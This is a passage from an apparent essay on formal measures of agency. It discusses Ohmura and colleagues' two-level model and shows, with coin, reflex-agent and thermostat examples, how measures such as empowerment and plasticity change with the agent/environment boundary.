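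In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi object to the intentional stance. They argue that predicting what a system will do is different from identifying the mechanism that makes it act, and that an observer who assumes a simple kind of agency may overlook a richer one. They distinguish four levels of agency: pursuing a goal, switching goals, generating goals and determining oneself as an agent. In their view, most formal work starts from the lowest level.

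Ohmura and his co-authors propose their own model, which has two levels of law. Suppose a machine has two levers and can hold either the sum or the difference of their positions at zero. The levers' positions completely determine both quantities, so neither can change unless a lever moves. But which quantity the machine is controlling doesn't depend on the levers and can change by its own rule. When the machine switches from the sum to the difference, feedback moves the levers to match. Ohmura and his co-authors identify the start of an action with this kind of change, which comes before its effects on the lower level, such as the movement of the levers.

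The model gives a clear sense in which an action can begin inside a system. But whether the upper level is independent depends on what the lower level includes. A physical machine has to store its current target somewhere, and if that storage is part of the lower level, the target depends on the lower level. Ohmura and colleagues also take the boundary between system and environment as given, and argue that it is needed before one can ask whether an action started inside. Their work therefore responds to the question about the source of action but not the one about individuality.

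### Arbitrary or conditional?

Speed depends on a frame of reference too. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving at 100 km/h relative to the track. Speed isn't arbitrary, because it has a definite value in each frame and a simple rule converts one value into the other. We can check how far agency is like this by moving the boundary between agent and environment and recalculating the measures.

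In the copy world, we can count the coin agent's coin as part of the agent or as part of the environment. In the second case, the agent observes the coin and copies it.

| Quantity | Coin inside the agent | Coin in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps that reach the goal | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Causal strength of A on Y | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Available empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| MEG for the goal Y = 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
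| Non-heteronomy | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Plasticity | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| I(A;Y given the environment's state) | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The first four quantities stay the same because they concern what the action does and how well it serves the goal. Non-heteronomy and plasticity change completely because they concern where the action comes from, and the coin agent's policy depends on its observations in only one of the two descriptions. The conditional mutual information also changes completely, because anyone who can see the coin already knows the action.

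Moving the boundary on the output side does change what the action does. Suppose the agent's signal passes through a switch as unreliable as the lamp's remote control. The agent's empowerment is 0.53 bits if the action is the signal, but 1 bit if it is the switch's position.

In both cases, someone with a detailed model can work out what each observer will find. Averaging over the coin turns a description with the coin outside into one with the coin inside. The three models of the thermometer are related in a similar way. Leaving out the blueprint makes the designer's choice part of the thermometer's mechanism, so the thermometer appears to adapt. For boundaries and variables, then, the measures depend on the frame but are not arbitrary.

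Goals are harder to defend because no calculation converts "wants Y = 0 in the XOR world" into "wants Y = 1 in the opposite world", and both fit everything the reflex agent would ever do. Changing the world can distinguish such readings if the system adapts, as the mouse does when someone moves the cheese. But the reflex agent follows the same rule whatever happens, so no experiment on its behaviour could distinguish them. An observer can prefer one reading because it matches the real environment or because it is simpler, but that preference is an extra assumption.

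When the answer depends on where the boundary is drawn, the purpose of the question often determines where to draw it. A homeowner who plans to rewire the heater needs to know whether the installed thermostat will still work, so the boundary should go around the device. The manufacturer wants to know whether next year's model will work with the rewired heater, so the boundary should include the designers. They will get opposite answers, and each can test their answer by rewiring a heater.
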